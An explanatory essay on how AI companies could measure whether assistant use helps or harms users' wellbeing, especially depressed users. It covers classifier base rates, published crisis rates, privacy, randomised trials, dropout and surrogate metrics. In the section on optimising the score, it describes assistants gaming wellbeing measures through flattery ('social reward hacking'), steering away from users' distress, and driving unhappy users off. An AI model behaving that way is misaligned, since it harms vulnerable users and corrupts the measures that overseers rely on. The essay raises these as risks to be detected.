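Anthropic studies Claude conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Researchers write fixed questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions and groups similar answers to open-ended ones into clusters, which Claude then describes. The tool drops clusters that contain too few people or conversations. Researchers see the counts and descriptions but never the conversations.

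Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside groups used the tool. One of them, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, is studying how people feel while using Claude, based on a sample of about 250,000 conversations. Its early results suggest that users are more positive when Claude is warm and push back when it refuses or disagrees.

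Those results depend on Claude's judgment of people's feelings, the least supported part of the tool. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Anthropic's first test of the tool didn't cover judgments of users' emotional state. In that test, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their cluster, but the appendix says this figure applies only to descriptions of topics.

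The appendix also explains how a badly written question can produce a false finding. If researchers ask Claude for each user's attitude to running, it will give one for every user, and might infer that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting down. If they ask what is wrong in each conversation, it will likewise report a problem in every one. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and not to use the open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is. These mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind a result.

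Claude's judgments may be more accurate when researchers test them first. For an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic refined its definitions on public data until Claude and human raters agreed more than 80% of the time. Anthropic also found that people's messages usually became more positive during conversations about advice, coaching or companionship. But people can sound more cheerful out of relief or politeness, or because they have given up on the subject.

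### Language markers of depression

Researchers have known for years that people with depression tend to use "I" and "me" more, as well as absolute words such as "always" and "never". *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* shows that these differences also appear in conversations with ChatGPT, along with differences in what people talk about and when.

| Measure | PHQ-8 below 10 | PHQ-8 of 10 or more |
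|---|---|---|
| Conversations about mental health | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Conversations suggesting loneliness or isolation | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. | 9.7% | 14.2% |
| First-person singular pronouns per 1,000 words | 25.3 | 30.8 |
| Absolute words per 1,000 words | 3.7 | 4.3 |

These are averages, and individuals in the two groups overlap a lot. Even in the group with more symptoms, 94% of conversations weren't about mental health. The best model for predicting from people's language whether they scored 10 or more had an AUC of 0.591. Given a random person from each group, it would score the one with more symptoms higher 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At its usual setting, it found 49% of the people who scored 10 or more, and 34% of the people it flagged were in that group, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random.

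Prediction works much better when people are already talking about their mental health. The Ash researchers trained a language model to estimate a user's PHQ-9 score from their first week of conversation and tested it on 422 other users. Its estimates were off by four points on average. At the threshold of 10, its AUC was 0.88, its sensitivity (the share of people above the threshold whom it flagged) was 92%, and its specificity (the share of people below the threshold whom it did not flag) was 64%. It was least accurate for users with minimal symptoms, placing only one of 29 in the right category. About 80% of the test users were above the threshold, so the model had learned to predict scores in the depressed range.

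A classifier can also appear to work for the wrong reason. The Ash paper describes research showing that many models for detecting depression in a widely used set of interviews had relied on the interviewer's scripted questions rather than on what the participants said.

### What the base rate does to a detector

Suppose a detector has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a company uses it on a million users, of whom 10% are depressed. It correctly flags 80,000 of the 100,000 depressed users and wrongly flags 90,000 of the other 900,000, so 47% of its flags are right. If only 1% of users are depressed, a detector with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 8,000 depressed users and 99,000 others, so only about 7% of its flags are right. The share falls mainly because there are far fewer depressed users to flag.

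If a share *p* of users are depressed, the general formula is

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

The table applies it to this detector and to three that researchers have tested. One of the three, also described in the Ash paper, used GPT-3.5 to look for depression in 91 people's diary entries. For the tested detectors, "depressed" means scoring at least 10 on the questionnaire. The specificity for ChatGPT histories is calculated from the published results.

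| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right if 10% are depressed | If 1% are depressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 90% | 47% | 7% |
| Ash conversations | 92% | 64% | 22% | 2.5% |
| Diary entries | 62% | 95% | 58% | 11% |
| ChatGPT histories | 49% | 68% | 14% | 1.5% |

Among Ash's own users, 91% of the model's flags were right, mostly because 80% of those users were depressed. If a general assistant used the same model and 10% of its users were depressed, nearly four in five flags would be wrong. The model might do even worse than that, because requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas give it much less evidence of whether someone is depressed.

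A detector that is unreliable about individuals can still give a good estimate of how many users are depressed, provided that the company knows its error rates. If the detector flags a share *f* of users, then

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, *f* is 17%, so *p* = (0.17 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 10%, which is correct. But if the specificity were really 88%, the same 17% would mean only about 7% of users were depressed. Error rates can also change when a new version of the assistant leads people to write differently, and the company could then mistake a change in the detector's errors for a change in users' wellbeing.

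### The rates that companies have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures. It estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. As Platformer pointed out, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million.

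OpenAI notes that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. It didn't publish error rates alongside the estimates. Suppose its method found 80% of the users with suicidal intent, wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest, and flagged 0.15% of users overall. The true rate would then be about 0.06%, and two-thirds of the flags would be wrong. The figures also miss people who are suicidal but never mention it to ChatGPT.

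In Anthropic's nearest equivalent, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations. The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted users over a week, Anthropic counted conversations, and they were looking for different things.

Neither company has published a rate for depression. OpenAI explains that depression is relatively common and that its work on suicide and self-harm already covered the most acute cases. But most people with depression aren't in immediate danger. About a quarter of the ChatGPT users who donated their histories scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. They weren't a representative sample, but a quarter is so far above 0.15% that OpenAI's figures clearly can't be used to estimate how many of its users are doing badly.

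Outsiders also have difficulty checking such figures. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says of the companies' usage reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Anthropic's pilot is a step towards changing this, although the outside groups still depended on Anthropic to run the tool and review its output.

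### Tests with simulated users

Before releasing an assistant, companies can test it by writing messages from imaginary users and grading its replies. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its latest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that clearly indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm. The rates were lower for longer conversations, at 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 78% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

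In another test, Anthropic took real conversations that users had shared through its feedback button, some of which older models had handled badly, and had newer models continue them from the middle. Opus 4.5 recovered 91% of the time, and Opus 4.1 recovered 36% of the time. The original users never saw the new replies.

OpenAI's benchmarks cover emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, an update in October 2025 raised GPT-5's score from 0.51 to 0.98 on emotional reliance and from 0.27 to 0.93 on mental health. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. More recently, OpenAI has said it is developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Outside organisations also run tests. When testers from Common Sense Media (2026) posed as users in crisis,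 Claude gave them crisis resources and persisted when they tried to change the subject.

All these scores describe how the model behaves. A simulated user has no job, friends or sleep that could get better or worse after the conversation, so the grader has to decide in advance which replies would help a real person. Clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Even if they had always agreed, their judgments would still be predictions about what helps.

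A benchmark's results also depend on which scenarios it includes. A model could pass every test about suicide and still write Clara six well-written excuses a week. A benchmark could include someone like her, but its designers would have to decide whether the assistant should write the excuse, ask how she is or encourage her to go to the lunch. They could only find out which is best for people like Clara by trying each response with real users and measuring how those users were doing some weeks later.

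Researchers also use simulated people to test whether a model can detect depression. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) describes an entry in a competition where the model had to work out from conversation whether a simulated person was depressed. The organisers had designed these characters to avoid direct questions about it. The correct answer is known because the organisers wrote it into the character. But a model that does well may have learned how language models portray depression, which could be quite different from how depressed people write.

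### Consent, privacy and wrong labels

People don't expect a request for a recipe to count towards an assessment of their mental health. Phang and colleagues automated their analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use to protect users' privacy, so nobody read the conversations. They stored only the classifiers' outputs, though they linked these to user accounts. They held that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing, and participants in the trial with MIT gave explicit consent.

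Asking for consent is right, but it changes who takes part. Someone who is ashamed of what they have told a chatbot is unlikely to donate the transcript.

A prediction that a user is depressed also creates new information about them, which they may never have told anyone. Anthropic's privacy rules for Insights treat it as a harm if someone can infer an identifiable person's medical condition, even when the data never states it. Before releasing the data from its pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users, and they couldn't. This protection relies partly on taking a new random sample for each study. Researchers therefore can't follow a user from one month to the next, which they would need to do to learn whether the user's life was improving.

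The harm of a wrong label depends on what the company does with it. An unnecessary banner is a minor annoyance. OpenAI has also described sending notifications to another person when a user may need support. If a company sent one for every flag in the example with a million users, it would alarm the friends and relatives of 90,000 people who weren't depressed. Checking the flags by hand first would take about 14,000 hours at five minutes each. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that already can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

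Wrong labels may also affect some groups more than others. The Ash paper cites a model, trained on white participants, that predicted depression from Facebook posts. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with white participants' symptom scores, but only 0.13 with Black participants' scores.

Secret screening could also drive people away from the one place where they talk about how they feel. The researchers who studied the donated ChatGPT histories suggest that an assistant could instead give users an optional summary of recurring themes in their conversations. A user who saw that they had asked about the same argument on 30 nights could decide for themselves what to make of it.

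### What happens when a company optimises the score

A company with a good measure of wellbeing would be tempted to train its assistant to raise users' scores. But the assistant could then learn to raise the scores without improving anyone's life. Phang and colleagues discuss a related danger, "social reward hacking", in which a model uses emotional cues such as flattery to get better ratings from users.

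A score based on conversations would be especially easy to game, because the assistant writes half of each conversation. In the study of donated histories, ChatGPT's replies alone contained some information about users' symptoms, so an assistant could improve a score based on the whole conversation by writing more cheerfully. Leaving out its replies wouldn't solve the problem, because the assistant also influences what users say. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are distressed and a classifier finds 80 of them. If the assistant learns to change the subject whenever someone mentions feeling low, and half of the 80 stop mentioning it, the classifier finds only 40. Measured distress has then halved only because those users can no longer talk to the assistant about feeling low.

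Surveys are harder for an assistant to influence, but it could still do so by being especially charming just before the questionnaire appears or by driving unhappy users away. If 100 of 1,000 users are depressed and 60 of them leave, the share who are depressed falls from 10% to about 4%, although nobody has recovered. A company can avoid this distortion by continuing to survey the people who leave.

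The objection is a good reason not to use a wellbeing score as a training reward, but a weaker reason not to measure wellbeing at all. A company could use the score only to check versions it has trained in other ways. Selection would still distort the score somewhat, because a company that tries 20 versions and releases the one with the best score will tend to pick one that was lucky or happens to suit the questionnaire. The company could then test the chosen version on new users with a different measure that wasn't used to select it, such as a clinician's interview.

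## Testing whether satisfaction and wellbeing come apart

Once a company has chosen a questionnaire, has users' consent, and can match their answers to its logs, it can look for two kinds of wellbeing gap. A gap in levels occurs when a user's ratings or fulfilment rate are high but the user is badly off, as with Clara's 95%. A gap in changes occurs when a new version of the assistant raises the metric but lowers wellbeing. The second kind is more serious for a company that uses the metric to choose between versions, because it would keep choosing harmful ones.

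A single survey is enough to find a gap between users' satisfaction and their wellbeing at one point in time. If users who score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, have 93% of their requests fulfilled and everyone else has 92%, the company can't use the fulfilment rate to tell who is badly off. The survey wouldn't show whether the assistant made anyone depressed. To find out whether the assistant affects satisfaction and wellbeing differently, the company needs an experiment.

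### Averages that hide harm to depressed users

Imagine a release that changes wellbeing by +1 point on a 100-point scale for the 90% of users who aren't depressed, and by −5 points for the 10% who are. The average change is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4

The company would see a small improvement and keep the release. If it had a million users, 100,000 depressed people would each be five points worse off.

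The remedy is to report results separately by baseline symptoms, the symptoms users had before the test began. If the company sorts users by symptoms measured afterwards, the release can change who counts as depressed. For example, it might raise some mildly unhappy users' PHQ-9 scores to 10 or 11, just enough to count as depressed. Adding them to the depressed group would lower its average score, so the harm would look like an improvement.

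The company also has to compare depressed users' scores on the new version with those of depressed users on the old version, not with their own earlier scores, because unusually high scores are partly due to chance. Suppose the average user scores 7 on the PHQ-9, and the scores of people who take it twice have a correlation of 0.84. People who score 18 the first time will then average about 7 + 0.84 × 11 = 16 the second time, even if nothing has changed. In a before-and-after comparison, that two-point drop would look like an effect of the new version.

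A company that tests 20 unaffected groups at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, so it should name in advance the groups that matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* reports a trial of the Flourish app with 486 students. The app's effects did not differ significantly by demographics or baseline mental health after correction for the number of comparisons. But if a tenth of the students were depressed, each arm would have had about 24 of them, and the trial could have reliably detected only a very large effect of about 0.8 standard deviations.

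### Differences between people and changes within a person

When a company has surveyed users several times, pooling all the answers and correlating them with engagement can be misleading. Suppose three people rate their wellbeing from 0 to 10 each month, and the company records how many minutes a day they use the assistant.

| Person | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
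| Ana | 10 min, 7.0 | 20 min, 7.5 | 30 min, 8.0 | 20 min, 7.5 |
| Ben | 40 min, 5.0 | 50 min, 5.5 | 60 min, 6.0 | 50 min, 5.5 |
| Carl | 70 min, 3.0 | 80 min, 3.5 | 90 min, 4.0 | 80 min, 3.5 |

Heavier users are worse off, and the correlation between the three people's average use and average wellbeing is −1. But each person feels better in the months when they use the assistant more, so the correlation within each person is +1. Correlating all nine pairs of numbers together gives −0.84, which hides the positive correlation within each person.

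To separate the two, the company can split each month's use into the person's average and that month's departure from it:

wellbeing = *a* + *b*₁ × (person's average minutes) + *b*₂ × (this month's minutes − person's average minutes)

In the example, *b*₁ is −0.067 and *b*₂ is +0.05. Someone who averages ten minutes more than another person scores 0.67 points lower on wellbeing, but in a month when a person spends ten minutes more than their own average, they score 0.5 points higher than usual.

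The signs could also be reversed, with healthy, organised people using a product most even though each user's heaviest months were their worst. This affects how to read the conflicting results for Ash and Character.AI. Van Swearingen and colleagues compared different people who had started at the same level, and found that those who used Ash on more days ended up more satisfied with life. Zhang and colleagues also mostly compared different people when they linked sustained use of Character.AI to lower wellbeing. Neither result shows whether a given user does better or worse in the weeks when they use the product more.

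The within-person figure controls for stable differences between people, such as personality and long-term illness, but it doesn't prove that using the assistant affects wellbeing. For example, Carl might use the assistant more in months when he is off work, and feel better because of the time off.

### Randomised tests of new versions

To learn how a release affects people, the company has to randomly assign users to the old or new version and follow both groups for weeks. Because the PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, following them for eight weeks would be more sensible than for two.

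If *d* is the effect the company wants to be able to detect, in standard deviations, the number of people it needs in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *d*. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

| Effect (standard deviations) | Depressed users needed per group | Recruits per group if a tenth are depressed |
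|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 174 | 1,740 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 15,700 |
| 0.06 | 4,360 | 43,600 |
| 0.02 | 39,250 | 392,500 |

Among Ash users, 0.1 standard deviations would be about 0.6 points on the PHQ-9. Few people would notice a difference that small in themselves, though it could matter across millions of users.

The harm in the invented release would be much easier to detect. If wellbeing has a standard deviation of 20 points, a fall of 5 points is 0.25 standard deviations, and the company needs 251 depressed users in each group, which means recruiting 2,510 users per group. The average change of +0.4 points is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 39,250 users per group. A company that recruited 2,510 users per group and looked only at the average would probably conclude that the release had no effect on wellbeing.

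To reduce the number of people it has to follow, the company can send a short questionnaire to 31,400 users and follow only the 3,140 who turn out to be depressed. It can also adjust for each person's starting score, which multiplies the required number by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the first and last scores. With a correlation of 0.7, the number needed per group falls from 1,570 to about 800. Kirk and colleagues made this adjustment when they compared roughly 800 people talking to a relationship-seeking AI with 800 talking to a relationship-avoiding one. They could estimate the difference in emotional health to within 0.05 standard deviations. Without the adjustment, the margin would have been about 0.1.

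Their trial also shows why it helps to test several strengths of a feature. People found the AI most engaging, and became most attached to it, when the researchers set the relationship-seeking multiplier to +0.5. Both measures were lower at +1, so a company that compared only the extremes would have missed the peak. The peak matters for real products because the researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like one set to about +0.3.

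In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, outside researchers ran a larger test of this kind on social media (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). They used a browser extension to reorder, remove or add posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce political hostility. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by just under 0.03 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People shown the alternatives spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X, which a company judging the rankings by time spent there would have counted as a success. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, and reported slightly fewer positive experiences on social media.

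*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer an optional mode designed and tested for long-term wellbeing, with measures such as reduced regret and progress towards people's goals. People who switched on such a mode would probably differ from those who didn't, since they would already be trying to change something, so a difference in wellbeing between the two groups might not be due to the mode. A company could instead give the mode immediately to a random half of the people who asked for it, and to the rest two months later.

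Small harms can also add up. Suppose ten releases in a year each lower depressed users' wellbeing by 0.02 standard deviations. Almost any test of a single release would miss the harm, but a test with about 390 depressed users per group could detect the total drop of 0.2. To run that test, the company would have to keep a randomly chosen group on the old version all year, which is awkward because the old version has to be maintained and may be worse in other ways.

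Following people for longer can also show how a system changes as it learns from its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment with a temporary intervention intended to improve users' digital wellbeing. The intervention led people to see and respond to different content. The recommender system then appears to have learned from those responses and changed what it showed after the intervention ended, reversing the intended effect. An assistant that is continually retrained on user feedback could undo an improvement in the same way, and a test that ended with the intervention would miss the reversal.

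### People who leave or stop answering

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become less comparable as people drop out. Suppose each of three versions goes to a separate group of 1,000 depressed users, all with a starting PHQ-9 score of 15.

| Version | What happens | Average among people still answering | Average among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Nobody changes | 15 | 15 |
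| New A | 200 rise to 20 and stop answering | 15 | 16 |
| New B | 200 fall to 5 and stop answering | 15 | 13 |

People may leave version A because they feel too ill to answer questions, and version B because they no longer need help. Retention falls by a fifth with both new versions, and the average among those who remain is 15 in every case, so the company can't tell from its own users which version did harm.

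It therefore has to survey everyone it assigned to a version, including those who have deleted the app, and analyse everyone in their original group. It should also draw participants from its full list of accounts, because a test that enrols people as they log in takes in too many heavy users and may miss people who open the assistant once a month.

Paying people to answer helps, but some will still refuse. Statisticians often give more weight to the people who answered if they resemble those who didn't. If only half of the users with severe symptoms respond, each one who responds counts twice. Zhao and colleagues used a version of this method to allow for uneven dropout in their ChatGPT trial. Their main analysis assumed that data were "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded answers, those who dropped out did no better or worse than those who stayed. This assumption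 is doubtful for depression, because two users might both score 12 in week four, and the one who stops answering may be the one who lost their job in week five.

A company can calculate the best and worst cases to see how much missing answers could matter. Suppose 90% of the old group and 80% of the new group answer, and 30% of those who answer in each group are depressed. The depression rate could then be anywhere from 27% to 37% in the whole old group, and from 24% to 44% in the whole new group. The new version might therefore have lowered the rate by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 17. These extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out. Phoning a random 200 of the people who didn't answer would narrow the range much more than emailing everyone again.

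Dropout is less worrying when it is equal across groups, but it still limits what a trial can show. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 answers to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, and found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. Their comparison is probably fair for people like those who stayed. The Ash results likewise come from people who had used the app on a median of 19 days out of 28.

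### When a short-term signal can replace a long-term outcome

Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, and most last two weeks or less. No company could follow thousands of depressed users for months after every change, so companies would like to measure something in the first week that predicts wellbeing two months later.

Medical researchers have the same problem and sometimes use a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. In cancer trials, for example, they may measure whether a tumour shrinks because waiting to see who survives would take years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one prediction. Let *S* be the early measurements, *X* what the company knew about a user beforehand, and *Y* wellbeing after two months. The company first uses older data, which include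 all three, to estimate

*h*(*s*, *x*) = the average *Y* among people with *S* = *s* and *X* = *x*

It then runs a short experiment, calculates *h* for each participant, and subtracts the old version's average from the new version's.

Suppose that in the older data, each extra point of satisfaction with the assistant goes with 2 more points of later wellbeing, and each extra evening a week with friends goes with 3 more. A release raises satisfaction by 0.5 points and reduces evenings with friends by 0.4 a week. The predicted effect on later wellbeing is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2 points. If satisfaction were the only surrogate, the predicted effect would be +1 point.

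Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Using only employment in the first six quarters, they estimated the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than if they had waited for the full results. But early employment is a natural guide to later employment, whereas a thumbs-up and a PHQ-9 score measure quite different things.

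The method needs three assumptions. First, the company must assign versions at random, or at least adjust for whatever determined which version each person got. Second, the early measurements must capture every way the version affects later wellbeing, so that among people with the same measurements, later wellbeing doesn't depend on which version they used. This is called the surrogacy assumption. Third, the relationship between early measurements and later wellbeing must be the same in the experiment as in the older data.

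Depression could break the surrogacy assumption, for one, if a release affects people in a way the early measurements miss. If an assistant gets better at writing Clara's excuses for skipping lunch with friends, her satisfaction score rises, but the score doesn't include the lunches she misses.

Depression can also affect both satisfaction and later wellbeing, so the two can be correlated even if satisfying users doesn't improve their wellbeing. Suppose 10% of users are depressed. Half of them are satisfied with the assistant, and their later wellbeing averages 30 out of 100. Of the other users, 80% are satisfied, and their later wellbeing averages 65. Suppose also that satisfaction has no effect on anybody's wellbeing. Satisfied users will still average 62.7 and dissatisfied users 57.4, because a larger share of the dissatisfied users are depressed. A company using the surrogate index would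 wrongly expect to add 5.3 points for each user it managed to satisfy. Including baseline symptoms in *X* removes this error, but not the error from depression that begins during the test.

The third assumption fails if a new version changes how satisfaction relates to wellbeing. Athey and colleagues give the example of online adverts. If past adverts were informative, people who clicked on them often bought something. A clickbait advert can get just as many clicks without interesting people in the product. Similarly, thumbs-up ratings may predict benefit while users give them for useful answers, but stop predicting it after a company releases a more flattering model.

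In the worst case, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes as the "surrogate paradox", a treatment makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate is good for the outcome. This can happen even when the surrogate and outcome are strongly correlated. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives a version for digital products, in which a change increases short-term engagement but fewer users stay in the long term.

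The paradox can also affect only some people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment may harm some people even if it makes the surrogate worse for nobody and the surrogate itself harms nobody. A company could check every user's satisfaction, find that none had fallen, and still miss the harm to users like Clara.

### Using a surrogate for some users and not others

Satisfaction may predict later wellbeing well for most people but badly for those with depression. Suppose an extra point of satisfaction raises later wellbeing by 2 points for the 90% of users who aren't depressed, but lowers it by 3 points for the 10% who are, because much of their satisfaction comes from avoiding things. The average effect is a gain of 1.5 points, so satisfaction would look like a sound surrogate for wellbeing in a study of all users.

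Statisticians use the term surrogate heterogeneity when a surrogate measure reflects the real outcome better for some people than for others. *Using a Surrogate with Heterogeneous Utility to Test for a Treatment Effect* (2022) advises against using a surrogate for everyone if a treatment might move the surrogate and the real outcome in opposite directions for some people. *Assessing Surrogate Heterogeneity in Real World Data Using Meta-Learners* (2025) estimates how much of a treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for in different kinds of people, to identify those for whom it works.

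*Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (Knowlton and Parast, 2025) proposes a clinical trial design that would also work well for evaluating an assistant. Researchers use a surrogate measure for people in whom it is valid, and measure the real outcome only in the rest. A company could rely on satisfaction after two weeks for users without depression, and spend its survey budget on following depressed users for two months. It would first need at least one long study that measures both satisfaction and wellbeing, to find out for which users satisfaction is a valid surrogate.

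### How well platforms' surrogates have worked

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), a Netflix team unconnected with the Character.AI research, tested the approach in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used 14 days of data to predict the results of experiments after 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the actual results about 95% of the time. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the predictions, 79% had a significant benefit after 63 days. These were 65% of all the changes that did. None of the changes it would have launched turned out to be significantly harmful.

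This is a good record, but the test was fairly easy. Most changes had no significant effect by either method, which makes agreement more likely. The long-term outcome also included the 14 days used to predict it, because it was the daily average of the same measure over all 63 days.

Other companies report similar experiences. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for a change to have opposite effects in the short and long run. The exceptions mainly involved pricing, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and the quality of content. Facebook found that people who were sent only relevant notifications spent less time on it at first, but more after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people searched more to complete the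 same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Even the long-term outcomes in these examples measure product use. They show that engagement over two weeks usually predicts later engagement, but not whether either predicts wellbeing.

The experts also distrusted surrogates based on ordinary user records, because people with more free time tend to be active both now and later, whatever the product does. They preferred to learn from past experiments how a surrogate relates to the long-term outcome. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) develops a method for this. A company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in its index, and few companies have that many. A surrogate learned from one kind of change, such as changes to notifications, may also fail for another, such as changes to ranking. Sigerson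 and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, though a few are enough to check a surrogate.

Simulated users would not remove the need for a test with real people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that a company using simulated users to predict long-term effects relies on two surrogates. The simulated reactions have to match people's short-term reactions, and the short-term reactions have to predict what happens to people later.

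### An audit procedure

1. Before the test, write down the metric, the wellbeing questionnaire, the cut-off for depression, the length of follow-up and the smallest harm that matters. The example below uses 0.1 standard deviations.
2. Invite users from the full list of accounts and measure their symptoms before anyone gets the new version.
3. Assign versions at random, with enough recruits to end up with at least 1,570 depressed users per group who answer the final survey.
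4. Survey everyone after four and eight weeks, including people who have left, and phone a random sample of those who don't answer. Stop the test if depressed users on the new version are clearly getting worse.
5. Report the change in the metric and the change in wellbeing separately for depressed users and everyone else.

With 1,570 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The table shows how to interpret the result if the new version raised the metric among depressed users.

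| Effect on depressed users' wellbeing | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | −0.19 to −0.05 | A wellbeing gap |
| −0.05 | −0.12 to +0.02 | Undecided, because harm above 0.1 is still possible |
| 0.00 | −0.07 to +0.07 | No harm that matters, but no sign that the metric tracks wellbeing |
| +0.12 | +0.05 to +0.19 | The metric and wellbeing rose together |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't by itself justify a release. In the second row, the company can't tell whether the new version has harmed people, and it should recruit more participants before deciding. If the metric falls while wellbeing rises, a company that trusted the metric would reject a version that helps people, although this isn't a wellbeing gap in the sense used here.

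A good result for one release is enough to approve that release, but not to trust the metric. Before trusting the metric, the company would have to repeat the test on perhaps a dozen varied releases and find that larger rises in the metric went with larger gains in depressed users' wellbeing, and that no release raised the metric while doing harm above the limit. Chance can create a false match, because a group that happens to contain more cheerful people will both give better ratings and report higher wellbeing. To address this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment's users at random and taking the change in the metric from one half and the change in wellbeing from the other. A metric that passes could replace the long survey for similar releases, but the company would need to test it again before relying on it for something new, such as a memory feature or a warmer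 personality.
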